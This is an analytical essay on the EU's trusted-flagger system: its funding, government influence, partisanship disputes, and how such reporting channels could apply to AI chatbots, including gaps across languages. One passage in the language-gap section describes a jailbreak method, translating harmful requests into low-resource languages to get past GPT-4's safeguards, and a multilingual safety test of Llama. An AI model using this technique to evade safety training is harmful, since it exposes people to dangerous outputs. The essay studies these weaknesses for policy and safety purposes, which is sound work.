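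Under a compulsory levy, companies would still fund watchdogs but could not choose which ones. If each of the 90 trusted flaggers needed two employees at €60,000 a year each, the total would be €10.8 million a year, which is very little for the largest platforms. The EU already charges those platforms an annual fee to fund their supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. That cap would be a poor model for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing however many people used its chatbot. A levy based on revenue or users would avoid this problem.

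Until April 2025, gambling companies in Britain made voluntary donations to charities of their choice for research, prevention and treatment. Since then, they have had to pay a levy, and public bodies decide how to spend it. The companies no longer choose which charities get the money, but the charities now have to satisfy the public bodies.

Public grants create the same dependence more directly, and they can end abruptly. After the US government halted aid in early 2025, organisations that track extremism and propaganda cut staff and programmes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* (2025). One organisation in Kosovo closed a weekly show. The government eventually cut 83% of USAID's programmes (King, *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies*, 2026). USAID had helped fund the most active of Meta's partners.

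A pooled fund collects money from several donors and lets an independent board choose the recipients. If five companies contribute equally and one leaves in anger, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an organisation funded only by that company would lose all of it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several charitable foundations to pay for independent safety research, with an initial commitment of more than $10 million.

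Pooled funding works less well when the donors want the same thing. No single developer could easily punish a recipient for criticising its chatbot, but all of them might dislike a recipient that campaigned for stricter liability laws. Foundations can balance the companies' influence, though they have their own favourite causes. A board that must raise money again every year will also think about what its largest donors want. Commitments of five years or more would give both the board and the recipients some protection if donors could not withdraw early.

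## Government influence and partisanship

Watchdogs that refuse company money often depend on public money instead, which raises two worries. A state might use flaggers to remove speech it has no power to ban, and flaggers might favour one political side. Either can happen without the other. A police unit could report illegal posts from every party equally and still pressure platforms into removals that no court would have ordered. A privately funded group with no government contact could report only its political opponents.

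### Notices and orders

A trusted flagger's notice gives its opinion that a post is illegal and leaves the decision to the platform, whereas an order comes from a court or public authority that has already decided. Article 9 of the DSA requires an order to state its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and say how the platform and the user can challenge it. The platform must tell the user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. Article 10 sets similar conditions for orders to hand over information about a user.

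A notice still carries some legal weight, because a platform that receives a well-founded notice of illegal content can become liable for leaving the content up. If it wrongly removes a lawful post, it usually risks little more than a complaint from the user. This imbalance is greater when the notice comes from a government, because the platform may also fear an order, a fine or an unfriendly law.

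The Global Network Initiative warns that a state body with trusted-flagger status could get the same result as an order while avoiding the safeguards that apply to orders. Flaggers report on their work only once a year, after the fact. The group says that orders require judicial oversight, which slightly overstates the contrast because administrative authorities can also issue them. But even an administrative order must give reasons and a way to challenge it.

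The DSA leaves room for government influence because it requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, and its recitals suggest police units as suitable applicants. Regulators have been more cautious so far. According to Jahangir, none of the 90 trusted flaggers is a law enforcement body or an EU agency. The few public bodies on the list include financial supervisors that report scams.

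Paragraph 31 of the Commission's draft guidelines would turn this caution into a recommendation that authorities able to issue Article 9 orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". A department of such an authority could still qualify as a trusted flagger if it had enough autonomy and no power to issue orders itself. In the draft's example of good practice, a regulator rejects a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell whether it was writing as a flagger or as an enforcer. In its example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as removal orders, although the department cannot issue such orders.

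The Global Network Initiative wants to close the exception for departments because the draft does not explain how much autonomy is enough. It also points out that a police unit with no power to issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19*, from two groups that defend free expression, recommends that regulators generally refuse the status to law enforcement. Such a rule would do little harm, because police units that know a lot about terrorist propaganda could still send ordinary notices, or seek an order when they need certainty.

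### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed giving Frontex, the EU's border agency, a centre to monitor public social media posts about borders and migration. The centre would notify platforms of illegal content, and Frontex would seek trusted-flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over user information.

Twenty-eight rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw these powers. They argue in their letter that platforms will "logically and inevitably" treat notices from Frontex as orders in disguise. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's own draft guidelines. EFF also signed the letter, and *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) adds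 that Frontex has a record of failing to protect people from serious abuses.

Paragraph 31, read literally, may not exclude Frontex, because Frontex is not a national authority and could only request orders. But the reasoning behind the draft's example of good practice also applies to Frontex, since a platform that rejected its notice would know that Frontex could then ask a national authority for an order against the same post.

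"Inevitably" is too strong. Platforms reacted to Providus's test reports once the Latvian authorities contacted them, but Spotify removed little even when jugendschutz.net approached it as a public institution.

The Commission says the centre is needed because smuggling networks use social media to organise crossings. In July, thousands of people crossed into Ceuta, a Spanish exclave in North Africa, within a few hours, and Politico reported that social media had played a central role. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Frontex would have to apply for the status. She expected regulators to approve the application because of the agency's "special expertise". Platforms would still decide for themselves how to handle Frontex's notices.

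That defence works well for advertisements by people smugglers. Even Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who opposes the broader plan, thinks removing those is legitimate. But the centre would also watch for disinformation and for the "instrumentalisation" of migration, meaning its use by hostile states to pressure the EU. Much of what people post on those subjects is lawful, and Article 22 gives nobody priority for reporting lawful posts. Staff who monitored both illegal and lawful content would have to keep the two strictly separate.

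The need to apply is also a weaker check than it sounds. Frontex is based in Warsaw, so under Article 22 it would apply to Poland's regulator. Refusing would mean turning down an EU agency after the Commission had publicly predicted its success.

In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2026), Virkkunen also points to users' right to appeal and says that platforms have restored millions of items after appeals under the DSA. This suggests that appeals work for many people who file them, but also that platforms remove a great deal by mistake. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the Frontex proposal.

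### REspect! and HateAid

In Germany the dispute concerns charities that receive public money. In September 2024 the country's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, accredited REspect! as its first trusted flagger. REspect! is a hotline run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg, and it looks for hate speech, terrorist material and other violent content in German, English and Arabic.

The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) promised in its announcement that platforms could now quickly remove "Illegal content, hate speech and fake news". False news is often legal, and trusted flaggers have no special standing to report legal content. Critics who feared that trusted flagger status would extend beyond illegal speech could therefore quote the regulator's announcement.

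Documents obtained by Friedrich Pürner, a German member of the European Parliament, showed that 95% of the REspect! hotline's funding came from a federal programme to promote democracy. The foundation was due to receive €424,562 in 2025, according to *German politicians and lawyers worry 'trusted flaggers' of online hate may curb* (Riffler and McCabe, 2025). HateAid, a charity that supports victims of online abuse and gained trusted flagger status in June 2025, was due to receive €424,823. The regulator replied that government grants do not prevent accreditation, which is correct under the DSA. Pürner objects that nobody seriously examined whether REspect! was independent of the state.

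Other critics point to personal ties. The European Conservative's *Germany's HateAid* calls the charity "para-governmental", partly because its co-director Josephine Ballon was deputy chair of the regulator's advisory board before the regulator accredited HateAid. HateAid's access was not unique, since the board also includes business associations and the federation of consumer organisations, which is also a trusted flagger. A regulator that accredits organisations represented on its own advisory board should still expect questions, and could avoid some by having someone else assess those applications.

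In Deutsche Telekom's *Josephine Ballon from HateAid* (2024), Ballon answers the charge of censorship by saying that trusted flaggers have no "magic delete button", because platforms check each notice and decide. She is right about the law, but her answer doesn't address whether flaggers are fair in choosing what to report.

Some reports also have consequences beyond removal. REspect! passes reports to the Federal Criminal Police Office, though the DSA does not require this, and insulting politicians is a crime in Germany in certain circumstances. Riffler and McCabe report that Robert Habeck, a Green minister in the last government, filed 805 criminal complaints. Alice Weidel, who leads the far-right AfD, filed hundreds, though her party wants to abolish the offence. The politicians filed these complaints themselves, so the figures don't show whose critics REspect! reports.

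Germany's 2025 change of government offers a better test, because REspect! kept its federal funding. If the hotline serves whoever funds it, it should have sent more notices about insults to the new ministers and fewer about insults to the old ones. Ministers probably attract more insults while in office anyway, so the comparison would have to account for how many illegal posts targeted each politician.

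Critics seem to care more about what a trusted flagger reports than about whether it receives government money. heise online's *Digital Services Act* notes that Germany's other two trusted flaggers, the consumer federation and an online retailers' association, have caused much less controversy. The consumer federation also receives federal money, but few people see a political motive in reports about dangerous toys.

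### The case against flaggers as a whole

Critics argue that lawful speech can be removed without any government secretly instructing a flagger. A ministry funds an organisation, a regulator accredits it, the law gives its notices priority, and removing a post is safer for the platform than keeping it. There is no order for a court to review, and the user may never learn who reported the post. For this reason, Kwaśniewski (2026) argues in *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* that the faults lie in the system's design, not in careless drafting.

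A letter published by ADF (2025), a conservative legal group, adds that the DSA's broad definition of illegal content could spread the strictest country's rules across the EU and perhaps beyond. EFF and ARTICLE 19, whose politics are quite different from ADF's, share part of this concern. They warn the Commission not to suggest that a notice about one country's law can show a platform that a post is illegal in another.

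The argument is strongest where a platform removes whatever flaggers report. But X refused most of e-Enfance's notices, and platforms in Germany left up most of the content that complaint bodies reported under the country's earlier law. These refusals show that a notice still differs from an order in practice, at least when a charity sends it.

### The Election Integrity Partnership and Murthy v. Missouri

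American critics can also cite *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), in which the US Supreme Court stated that a state may not get private parties to do what the constitution forbids it to do. Their main example was the Election Integrity Partnership, which four research organisations, including Stanford University's Internet Observatory, formed in 2020 to track false claims about how to vote and whether the election was fair. Its analysts opened most of its 639 cases themselves, while others came from election officials and outside groups. The analysts sent some of the posts in these cases to platforms.

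*The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's own account, reports that the platforms acted on 35% of the links the partnership flagged. They labelled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning screen in front of about 1%. They took no action on almost two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were following orders.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government over its wider contacts with platforms about the election and the pandemic. A district judge barred many of these contacts in 2023, and an appeals court upheld a narrower ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

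The Court ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future contacts, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of government action. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had often used their own judgement. It did not decide whether officials had coerced platforms or only tried to persuade them. Three dissenting justices thought officials had coerced Facebook in the case of one plaintiff.

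The ruling therefore left open whether the government had acted unlawfully. A few weeks earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. After *Murthy*, the difficulty for users is proving that a particular removal is connected to a particular official. A German user whose post REspect! reported could face a similar obstacle if the platform never told them about the notice.

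Public money was part of the American dispute too. Stanford said no government money had paid for its work on the 2020 election, though it and the University of Washington, another member, later received a federal research grant. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal officials from funding or taking part in unconstitutional censorship of Americans.

### American sanctions on European campaigners

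In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on five critics of American platforms, accusing them of organising efforts to make the platforms suppress American views. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Ballon and her co-director at HateAid, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers; and Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH. Ahmed, who was in the United States, went to court to challenge his deportation, Lawfare reports.

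The State Department cited HateAid's role as a trusted flagger, according to DW. The department accused Melford's organisation of using American taxpayers' money to compile blacklists of media outlets, which she denied. But the visa bans did not depend on American funding, so an organisation could not have protected itself by refusing US grants.

Von Hodenberg told the European Parliament that HateAid was preparing for the loss of bank accounts and digital services, most of which American companies provide to European organisations. According to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action*, her colleague Ballon described a more immediate problem. The US House Judiciary Committee had demanded emails from platforms and published thousands of pages of them, removing the names of platform employees but not those of charity and Commission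 staff. Flaggers now have to consider that any message they send to an American company might become public with their names on it.

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority presents the DSA as a system of foreign censorship. The committee's Democrats reply in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* that this gives the false impression that trusted flaggers force platforms to remove huge amounts of content. The Democrats are right about volume, since trusted flaggers send a tiny share of all notices. But even a small number of notices could do harm if they targeted one side's speech.

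Business representatives whose members the DSA regulates also condemned the visa bans. Dehmel, Freytag and Rabe (2025), in *Joint Statement by Business Representatives on the DSC Advisory Board*, said that the American action raised serious questions about respect for European law. HateAid itself warned that without clear support from the German government and the Commission, nobody would dare to denounce abuses by American technology companies. EFF and ARTICLE 19 propose that the EU protect flaggers from abusive campaigns, but an EU rule can do little to stop the United States from denying them visas.

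### Was the flagging one-sided?

The 21 accounts that most often spread the false stories the Election Integrity Partnership tracked all supported Trump. Critics take this as evidence of bias, while the researchers thought it reflected who was making false claims about the election. The count is consistent with either explanation because the partnership chose which stories to track.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from October 2020. Accounts that had shared pro-Trump hashtags were later suspended 4.4 times as often as those that had shared pro-Biden hashtags. But they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced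 unequal suspensions, though the study doesn't rule out bias. It also looked at suspensions by Twitter, not at reports from flaggers.

To check a flagger for bias, someone needs to know how many reportable posts each side produced. Suppose one side posted 800 illegal threats and the other posted 200. A flagger that reported 80 from the first side and 20 from the second would have caught 10% of each, so its four-to-one ratio would not be evidence of bias. If each side had posted 500 threats, the same reports would cover 16% of the first side's threats and 4% of the second's.

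Trusted flaggers' annual reports do not show whether a flagger is politically biased, because they do not cover the politics of the people who posted, and nobody counts the posts that a flagger saw but did not report. A regulator could ask a politically mixed panel to judge a random sample of posts without knowing which ones the flagger had reported, then compare the flagger's choices with the panel's.

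### Two complaints about abortion

Trusted flaggers have to name a law that a post breaks, which limits their influence. But much of what people complain about in chatbots is lawful. A successful report can also change what a chatbot tells everyone. Users are not told about the change, may not notice it, and have nothing to appeal against.

Governments have already objected to lawful chatbot answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. Missouri had earlier led a lawsuit against federal pressure on social media platforms. If a state could send such complaints through a friendly accredited organisation, the pressure would be much harder to detect.

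Suppose a reproductive rights group and an anti-abortion group each complain that a chatbot's answers on abortion favour the other side. Some of what they allege will be a matter of fact. If the chatbot tells a user that abortion is legal at a stage when her state bans it, the anti-abortion group can prove the error by citing the statute. If it says that abortion causes breast cancer, the reproductive rights group can cite the major medical bodies that reject that claim. The developer should correct both errors, whoever reports them.

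Unequal treatment can also be tested. A tester could ask for 200 persuasive speeches in favour of abortion rights and 200 against, with otherwise identical wording. If the chatbot added an unrequested counterargument to 30% of the speeches in favour and 10% of those against, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 12 to 28 percentage points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. On this task, the reproductive rights group would be right and its opponents wrong. Another task could give the opposite result, for example if the chatbot summarised the arguments for abortion rights more generously than those against.

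A developer cannot determine by experiment whether a chatbot should write "fetus" or "unborn child". Each term signals a moral position to some readers, and an answer that used both would satisfy few of them. Equal treatment is not always accurate either, because a chatbot that gave a false medical claim and its refutation the same space would mislead people. The developer has to make a choice that some users will resent. If only one side's group has a priority channel, the developer will hear that group's objections first, and will hear them as coming from an officially recognized watchdog.

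Correcting a bias that one group complained about may also create the opposite bias. A developer that trained the chatbot to stop adding counterarguments to speeches for abortion rights might overcorrect, so that the chatbot added them mainly to speeches against abortion rights. The developer would need to rerun both halves of the test after the change, even if only one group had complained.

### Keeping a channel fair

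Limiting accreditation to defined harms would keep most of these disputes out of the priority queue. A mandate could cover child sexual abuse material, encouragement of suicide, fraud or wrong voting dates, but not "bias" or "disinformation" in general. Both abortion groups could still complain through the ordinary form. The mandate would still have to cover unlawful discrimination, such as a hiring system that favours men, a form of bias the law already defines. The limit would also need defending over time, since the Frontex proposal shows how easily a mandate to fight smuggling can grow to include disinformation.

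For reports that touch on politics, the developer could apply the same test to all sides by repeating each prompt with its political direction reversed. The employee who judges the results does not need to know who sent the report. Because a report's priority depends on the sender's identity, a different employee can order the queue. This protects against favouritism between senders, but not against a political leaning that the reviewers share.

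Publication would help outsiders detect state influence and partisanship. The Global Network Initiative asks platforms to tell users when a flagger belongs to or is affiliated with a government, and to publish separate acceptance rates for government and other flaggers. A developer could do the same for flaw reports and say what it changed in response. People would then have some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. The published record should name organisations, not individual employees, given what happened to HateAid's staff. Details of exploitable flaws would have to remain unpublished until the flaws were fixed.

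Regulators could also accredit rival groups. If both abortion organisations had the status, neither could claim that the system excluded it, and each would have a reason to expose the other's weak evidence. But accrediting both would not make the reporting balanced. The better-funded group might send ten times as many reports, and a developer trying to please both might make the chatbot avoid the subject, leaving a woman who needs medical information with no answer. A regulator would also have to decide which disagreements have two sides and which groups speak for them. Groups that campaign for and against abortion may be a sensible check on each other, but a hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material has no legitimate rival.

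## Gaps across languages and countries

A developer could treat every political side alike and still neglect some users because of the language they speak. A model may behave worse in one language than in others, while no organisation may be monitoring it in that language and the company may employ nobody who can judge a report about it. These gaps tend to occur together and make each other harder to notice. If nobody looks for a fault, nobody reports it, and a company that receives no reports in Burmese has little reason to hire people who read Burmese.

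### One election in two languages

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) questioned six leading models in June about voting in ten US states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask and five built on a false or misleading claim, such as that fraud in postal voting is widespread. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, producing 2,400 answers.

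On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones were. Each figure comes from 900 answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about individual models is weaker, because each gave only 150 such answers per language. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish, a drop too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

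About 10 points of the 16-point gap came from Spanish answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The rest came from outdated or wrong answers, which rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. When asked whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Incomplete answers produce few complaints because a voter who gets half of a rule can't tell that the rest is missing.

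The gap almost disappeared on the questions built on false claims. The models refuted 91% of them in English and 89% in Spanish, probably because journalists had already debunked the best-known claims repeatedly. A developer that tested only for election disinformation would have concluded that its model worked as well in Spanish as in English.

De la Fuente told the news outlet Factchequeado that the models may be less precise in Spanish because fewer sources are available, according to ISD. However, the study attributes most of the gap to omission rather than missing knowledge. Spanish answers more often cited no source, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited Spanish answers to ordinary questions were complete. The models may have searched the web less often for questions in Spanish, which a developer could fix.

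The researchers asked each question only once, tested five of the six models through programming interfaces instead of the consumer products, and chose states whose rules had recently changed. The error rates may therefore be higher than a typical voter would encounter. These choices do not explain the difference between the languages, since the same conditions applied to both.

The gap was already visible before the 2024 election, when Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most of the five models it covered did worse in Spanish. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes significant gaps between English and Spanish in a much larger collection, 151,872 answers from seven AI products.

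English is not always the safer language, though, and some questions show no gap. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) asked models why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election had been annulled. In two of three test rounds without web search, Qwen3.7 Plus, a Chinese model, confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. A watchdog that tested only in Russian would have missed the false answer given to Romanian speakers. On two questions about US elections, the same project confirmed no meaningful language difference in any of seven models.

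### Harmful requests in smaller languages

Problems have been worse in low-resource languages, which have much less training text than Spanish. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful English requests into these languages, compared with under 1% when the requests were left in English, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. They counted an attack as successful if any one of several languages worked, so the rate for a single language was lower.

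*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, using 75 harmful requests, each in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375, or 9.3%, in the other five languages. Zero in English would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal. The paper suggests that 9.3% is so far below 79% because of two more years of multilingual safety training, but the two tests used different models and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence for this.

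The worst result was in Yoruba, where 6 of 25 requests that included a passage of context produced unsafe answers. Yoruba may therefore need the most attention, but its result is also the least certain, because software translated the requests and labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six unsafe ones.

People already depend on these systems. *LSR* (2026) describes AI being introduced in health, legal and government settings in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries without safety evaluations in the languages people use there. It found no published work that systematically tested model safety in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo.

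Developers also use guard models, which screen messages for harmful content. One covers 119 languages, but much of the multilingual data behind such models is machine-translated English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that test prompts adapted to a local culture exposed failures that translated prompts missed. For instance, a Hausa translation of a question about American voting machines won't reveal how a chatbot responds to a rumour about a religious group in northern Nigeria.

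### Where the trusted flaggers are

A local organisation might know that rumour, but public accreditation is available in few countries. Only organisations based in the EU can become trusted flaggers, and even there they are spread unevenly, according to the European Commission's list, which has entries up to 31 March 2026.

| Trusted flaggers per country | Countries |
|---|---|
| 10 | Italy |
| 8 | Austria, France |
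| 5 | Lithuania |
| 4 | Germany, Greece, Netherlands |
| 3 | Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Romania |
| 2 | Denmark, Latvia, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| 1 | Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta |
| 0 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Spain |

Lithuania, with fewer than 3 million people, had more trusted flaggers than Germany, with more than 80 million. Poland and Spain, which together have about as many people as Germany, had none. According to Jahangir, by 6 November the total had risen from 71 to 90 and the number of countries with at least one flagger from 21 to 22, so most of the new flaggers were in countries that already had some.

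A country with an empty row may still have capable organisations. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to give a regulator the powers the DSA requires. Without such a regulator, a helpline in Madrid had nobody to accredit it. Portugal accredited its first two flaggers in March 2026. The scheme is also young. Euronews (2024) reported that only Austria and Finland had accredited any flaggers by July 2024.

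Coverage also varies by subject, which the totals don't show. All three of Estonia's flaggers deal with commercial matters such as copyright and fraud, and none covers hate speech or the protection of minors. Six of Italy's ten cover intellectual property. Of the 71 organisations on the list, 25 cover illegal speech, and they are in only 15 countries.

The Commission does not list the languages in which each organisation works. The websites of the seven organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues studied covered ten languages, but an organisation's staff may not be able to assess posts in every language its website uses. Counting organisations by country also misses work such as REspect!'s monitoring of Arabic content in Germany. According to BIPT, one of Belgium's regulators, an organisation that serves Turkish or Arabic speakers there must still apply in Dutch, French or German, and can use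 English only as a supplement. This requirement is reasonable for a public authority, but it adds to the work of applying.

Meta's partner programme covers 113 countries, far more than the EU list. But Meta doesn't break the programme down by language or region, so nobody outside the company can draw up a similar table. Its page about bringing local context to global standards has also shown Bosnian readers a notice that it is not yet available in Bosnian.

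### Who can judge the reports

The DSA requires very large platforms to publish how many moderators they assign to each official EU language. X's first such report, from autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German, two in Italian and one each in Dutch and Polish. By the following spring, its moderators covered seven EU languages, down from 11. An accurate notice in Dutch could therefore have been given priority and still been delayed because only one moderator worked in that language.

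These figures are old and describe one platform. They also don't show how many posts each moderator had to review or how much of the review was automated. The requirement does not cover languages such as Turkish or Burmese, because they are not official EU languages.

A language label can be correct but too broad to send a post to the right reviewer. In 2022 the consultancy BSR, which Meta had hired to review its conduct during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, found that posts in Palestinian Arabic might not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect.

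The leading AI developers do not appear to publish comparable staff figures. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine will not compel OpenAI to do so, because the DSA requires the breakdown by language only from platforms. A developer can use its own models to read a report in almost any language, so it may need fewer linguists than a platform did in 2018, but it still needs someone who can tell when a model has misread a report.

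### Myanmar, 2017–18

Facebook's conduct in Myanmar is the best-known case of all three gaps at once. Many people there used the internet mainly through Facebook. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years, and local groups and researchers had warned the company about it.

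That September, two chain messages spread through Facebook Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and the other warned Muslims of violence by Buddhist nationalists. Both gave 11 September as the date. Messenger had no reporting button in Myanmar, so local organisations emailed people they knew at Facebook. By their account, the company learned of the messages more than four days after they began to circulate. That delay does not include the time Facebook then took to respond.

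In an interview in April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, credited the company's systems with detecting the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had detected the messages themselves. They asked for a proper way to escalate emergencies, more investment in moderation, contact with the engineers who could fix recurring problems, and openness about results. A charity that reports chatbot flaws today could make several of the same requests.

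Zuckerberg apologised and said the company was adding dozens of reviewers who knew Burmese. Reuters reported that August that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak the language, and that the number had since grown to about 60. By November it was 99. Facebook also said that its own systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. In late 2017 they had found only 13%, and the company had depended on other people to find the rest.

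The case is mainly evidence of problems with reporting. The groups had no recognised channel and relied on personal contacts, and the company had launched a product in a language that hardly any of its reviewers could read. Faster replies would not have stopped the army, whose campaign began before the chain messages spread.

### Why the worse-served language can look safer

A company that assigns staff according to where reports come from can make these gaps worse. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in English and 3,000 in Burmese over a year. English speakers report 10% of the harms, and Burmese speakers, who may have no form they can read and no organisation to help them, report 1%. The developer receives 100 reports in English and 30 in Burmese, so it assigns more staff to English even though the chatbot harmed three times as many people in Burmese.

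If the developer then divides 13 reviewers in proportion to the reports, English gets ten, or one for every 100 harms, and Burmese gets three, or one for every 1,000. Burmese speakers wait longer for answers, and some stop reporting, as two of the partners Internews interviewed did. If their reporting rate fell to 0.5%, the developer would receive 15 reports and might conclude that the chatbot had improved.

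A rise in reports can also be mistaken for a decline in the chatbot's behaviour. If a new organisation in Yangon raised the reporting rate from 1% to 5%, reports would rise from 30 to 150 even though the chatbot had not changed. A developer that judged its local team by the number of complaints would have a reason to keep that organisation out.

Reports can reveal that a fault exists, but the developer needs another source, such as a sample of conversations, to compare languages. If harm occurred in 0.1% of English conversations and 0.3% of Burmese ones, checking 10,000 representative conversations in each language would find about 10 harms in English and 30 in Burmese, correctly showing that harm is more common in Burmese.

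### Recruiting and paying local groups

Regulators and developers could invite applications from organisations that cover neglected languages instead of waiting for whoever applies. A sensible first step for the EU would be to add each trusted flagger's working languages to the Commission's list. If regulators limit the number of trusted flaggers, a separate limit for each language would stop organisations that cover well-served languages from taking all the places.

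Language alone is a poor basis for recruitment, however. When ISD asked how Arizona voters could fix a ballot signature that officials could not verify, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline. A group in Phoenix would be more useful here than a charity in Madrid, which could judge the grammar of a Spanish answer but would probably not know that Arizona now allows five calendar days instead of five business days.

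Small groups will also need money. One trusted flagger spent 200 hours on its application, which would take up about 4% of a year's working time for an organisation with three employees. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) criticises developers' multilingual projects for relying on machine-translated text and giving local communities too few resources. She adds that most of the people who judge whether a model's answers are safe are technical experts from well-off backgrounds, and few have regional knowledge.

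A fixed yearly payment would suit this work better than a fee per report. Per-report fees would reward volume and leave a group unpaid for months in which it tested carefully and found no fault. A pooled fund would be a safer source of money than the developer.

### Translating reports and testing without them

Machine translation would let a small review team accept reports in many languages, but it has failed badly. Reuters found that Facebook's software had translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Current systems translate far better, but an accurate translation can still leave a coded threat unclear, such as the instruction to "go kiss him" that one of Meta's partners had to explain.

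A reviewer who checks a flaw report by translating its Yoruba prompt into English may get a harmless answer, because the fault occurs only in Yoruba. In the Llama test, the model would have passed that check on all 75 requests. The reviewer should repeat the original prompt in the original language and use the translation only to understand the result. If the meaning is in doubt, the reviewer can compare two separate translations. If they disagree, someone who speaks the language should read the report.

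Where no local organisation exists, the developer can run its own tests in the local language. If it asked each of 50 risky questions 149 times, enough to be fairly sure of catching a fault that appears in 2% of answers, it would generate 178,800 answers across the EU's 24 official languages. A large developer could do this cheaply. Software could sort the answers first, since there would be too many for people to read. A fluent speaker who checked 5% of the answers in one language, at a minute each, would need about six hours, plus time for any others the software had marked as harmful.

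De la Fuente and colleagues recommend something similar for elections, where non-English answers would have to meet the same standard of completeness as English ones. Routine testing would catch the missing deadlines that voters never notice. It would be worse at finding harms that nobody at the company had imagined, and local people would still have to write many of the test questions. Testing can therefore only partly make up for a missing watchdog.

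### When reporting is dangerous

In some countries, the people best placed to report harm would risk their safety by doing so. A UN team investigating atrocities in Myanmar found a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the team. Commenters called for him to be killed. The team reported the post four times through the ordinary channel, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. The company removed it several weeks later, after the team went through a personal contact. A priority channel might have helped, but a record of who used it could have exposed other people to the same threats.

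Such records can leak from inside a company. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors had accused him and a colleague of passing on private information about critics of the Saudi government. A developer should therefore let very few employees see who sent a sensitive report, and remove names before passing the evidence to anyone else.

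Public accreditation can put watchdogs in more danger where the government is hostile. The EU's model requires a national regulator to examine an organisation's staff and funding and then publish the organisation's name. In Myanmar under military rule, that would give the authorities a list of suspects. A group in exile or an international organisation could submit reports for people inside the country, although it would have to check their evidence from a distance. Paying watchdogs can also put them at risk. Russia and Georgia, for example, have laws that can force organisations with foreign funding to register as serving foreign interests, so a grant meant to support a watchdog could give officials a reason to investigate it.

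Keeping reporters' names secret would protect them but make outside scrutiny harder. As a compromise, a developer could publish the number of reporters for each language or large region and let an outside auditor see the names. Publishing totals for single countries would be riskier, because if a country had only one partner organisation and few groups capable of the work, officials could guess which group it was.

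## Deadlines, publication and penalties: designing a channel for AI

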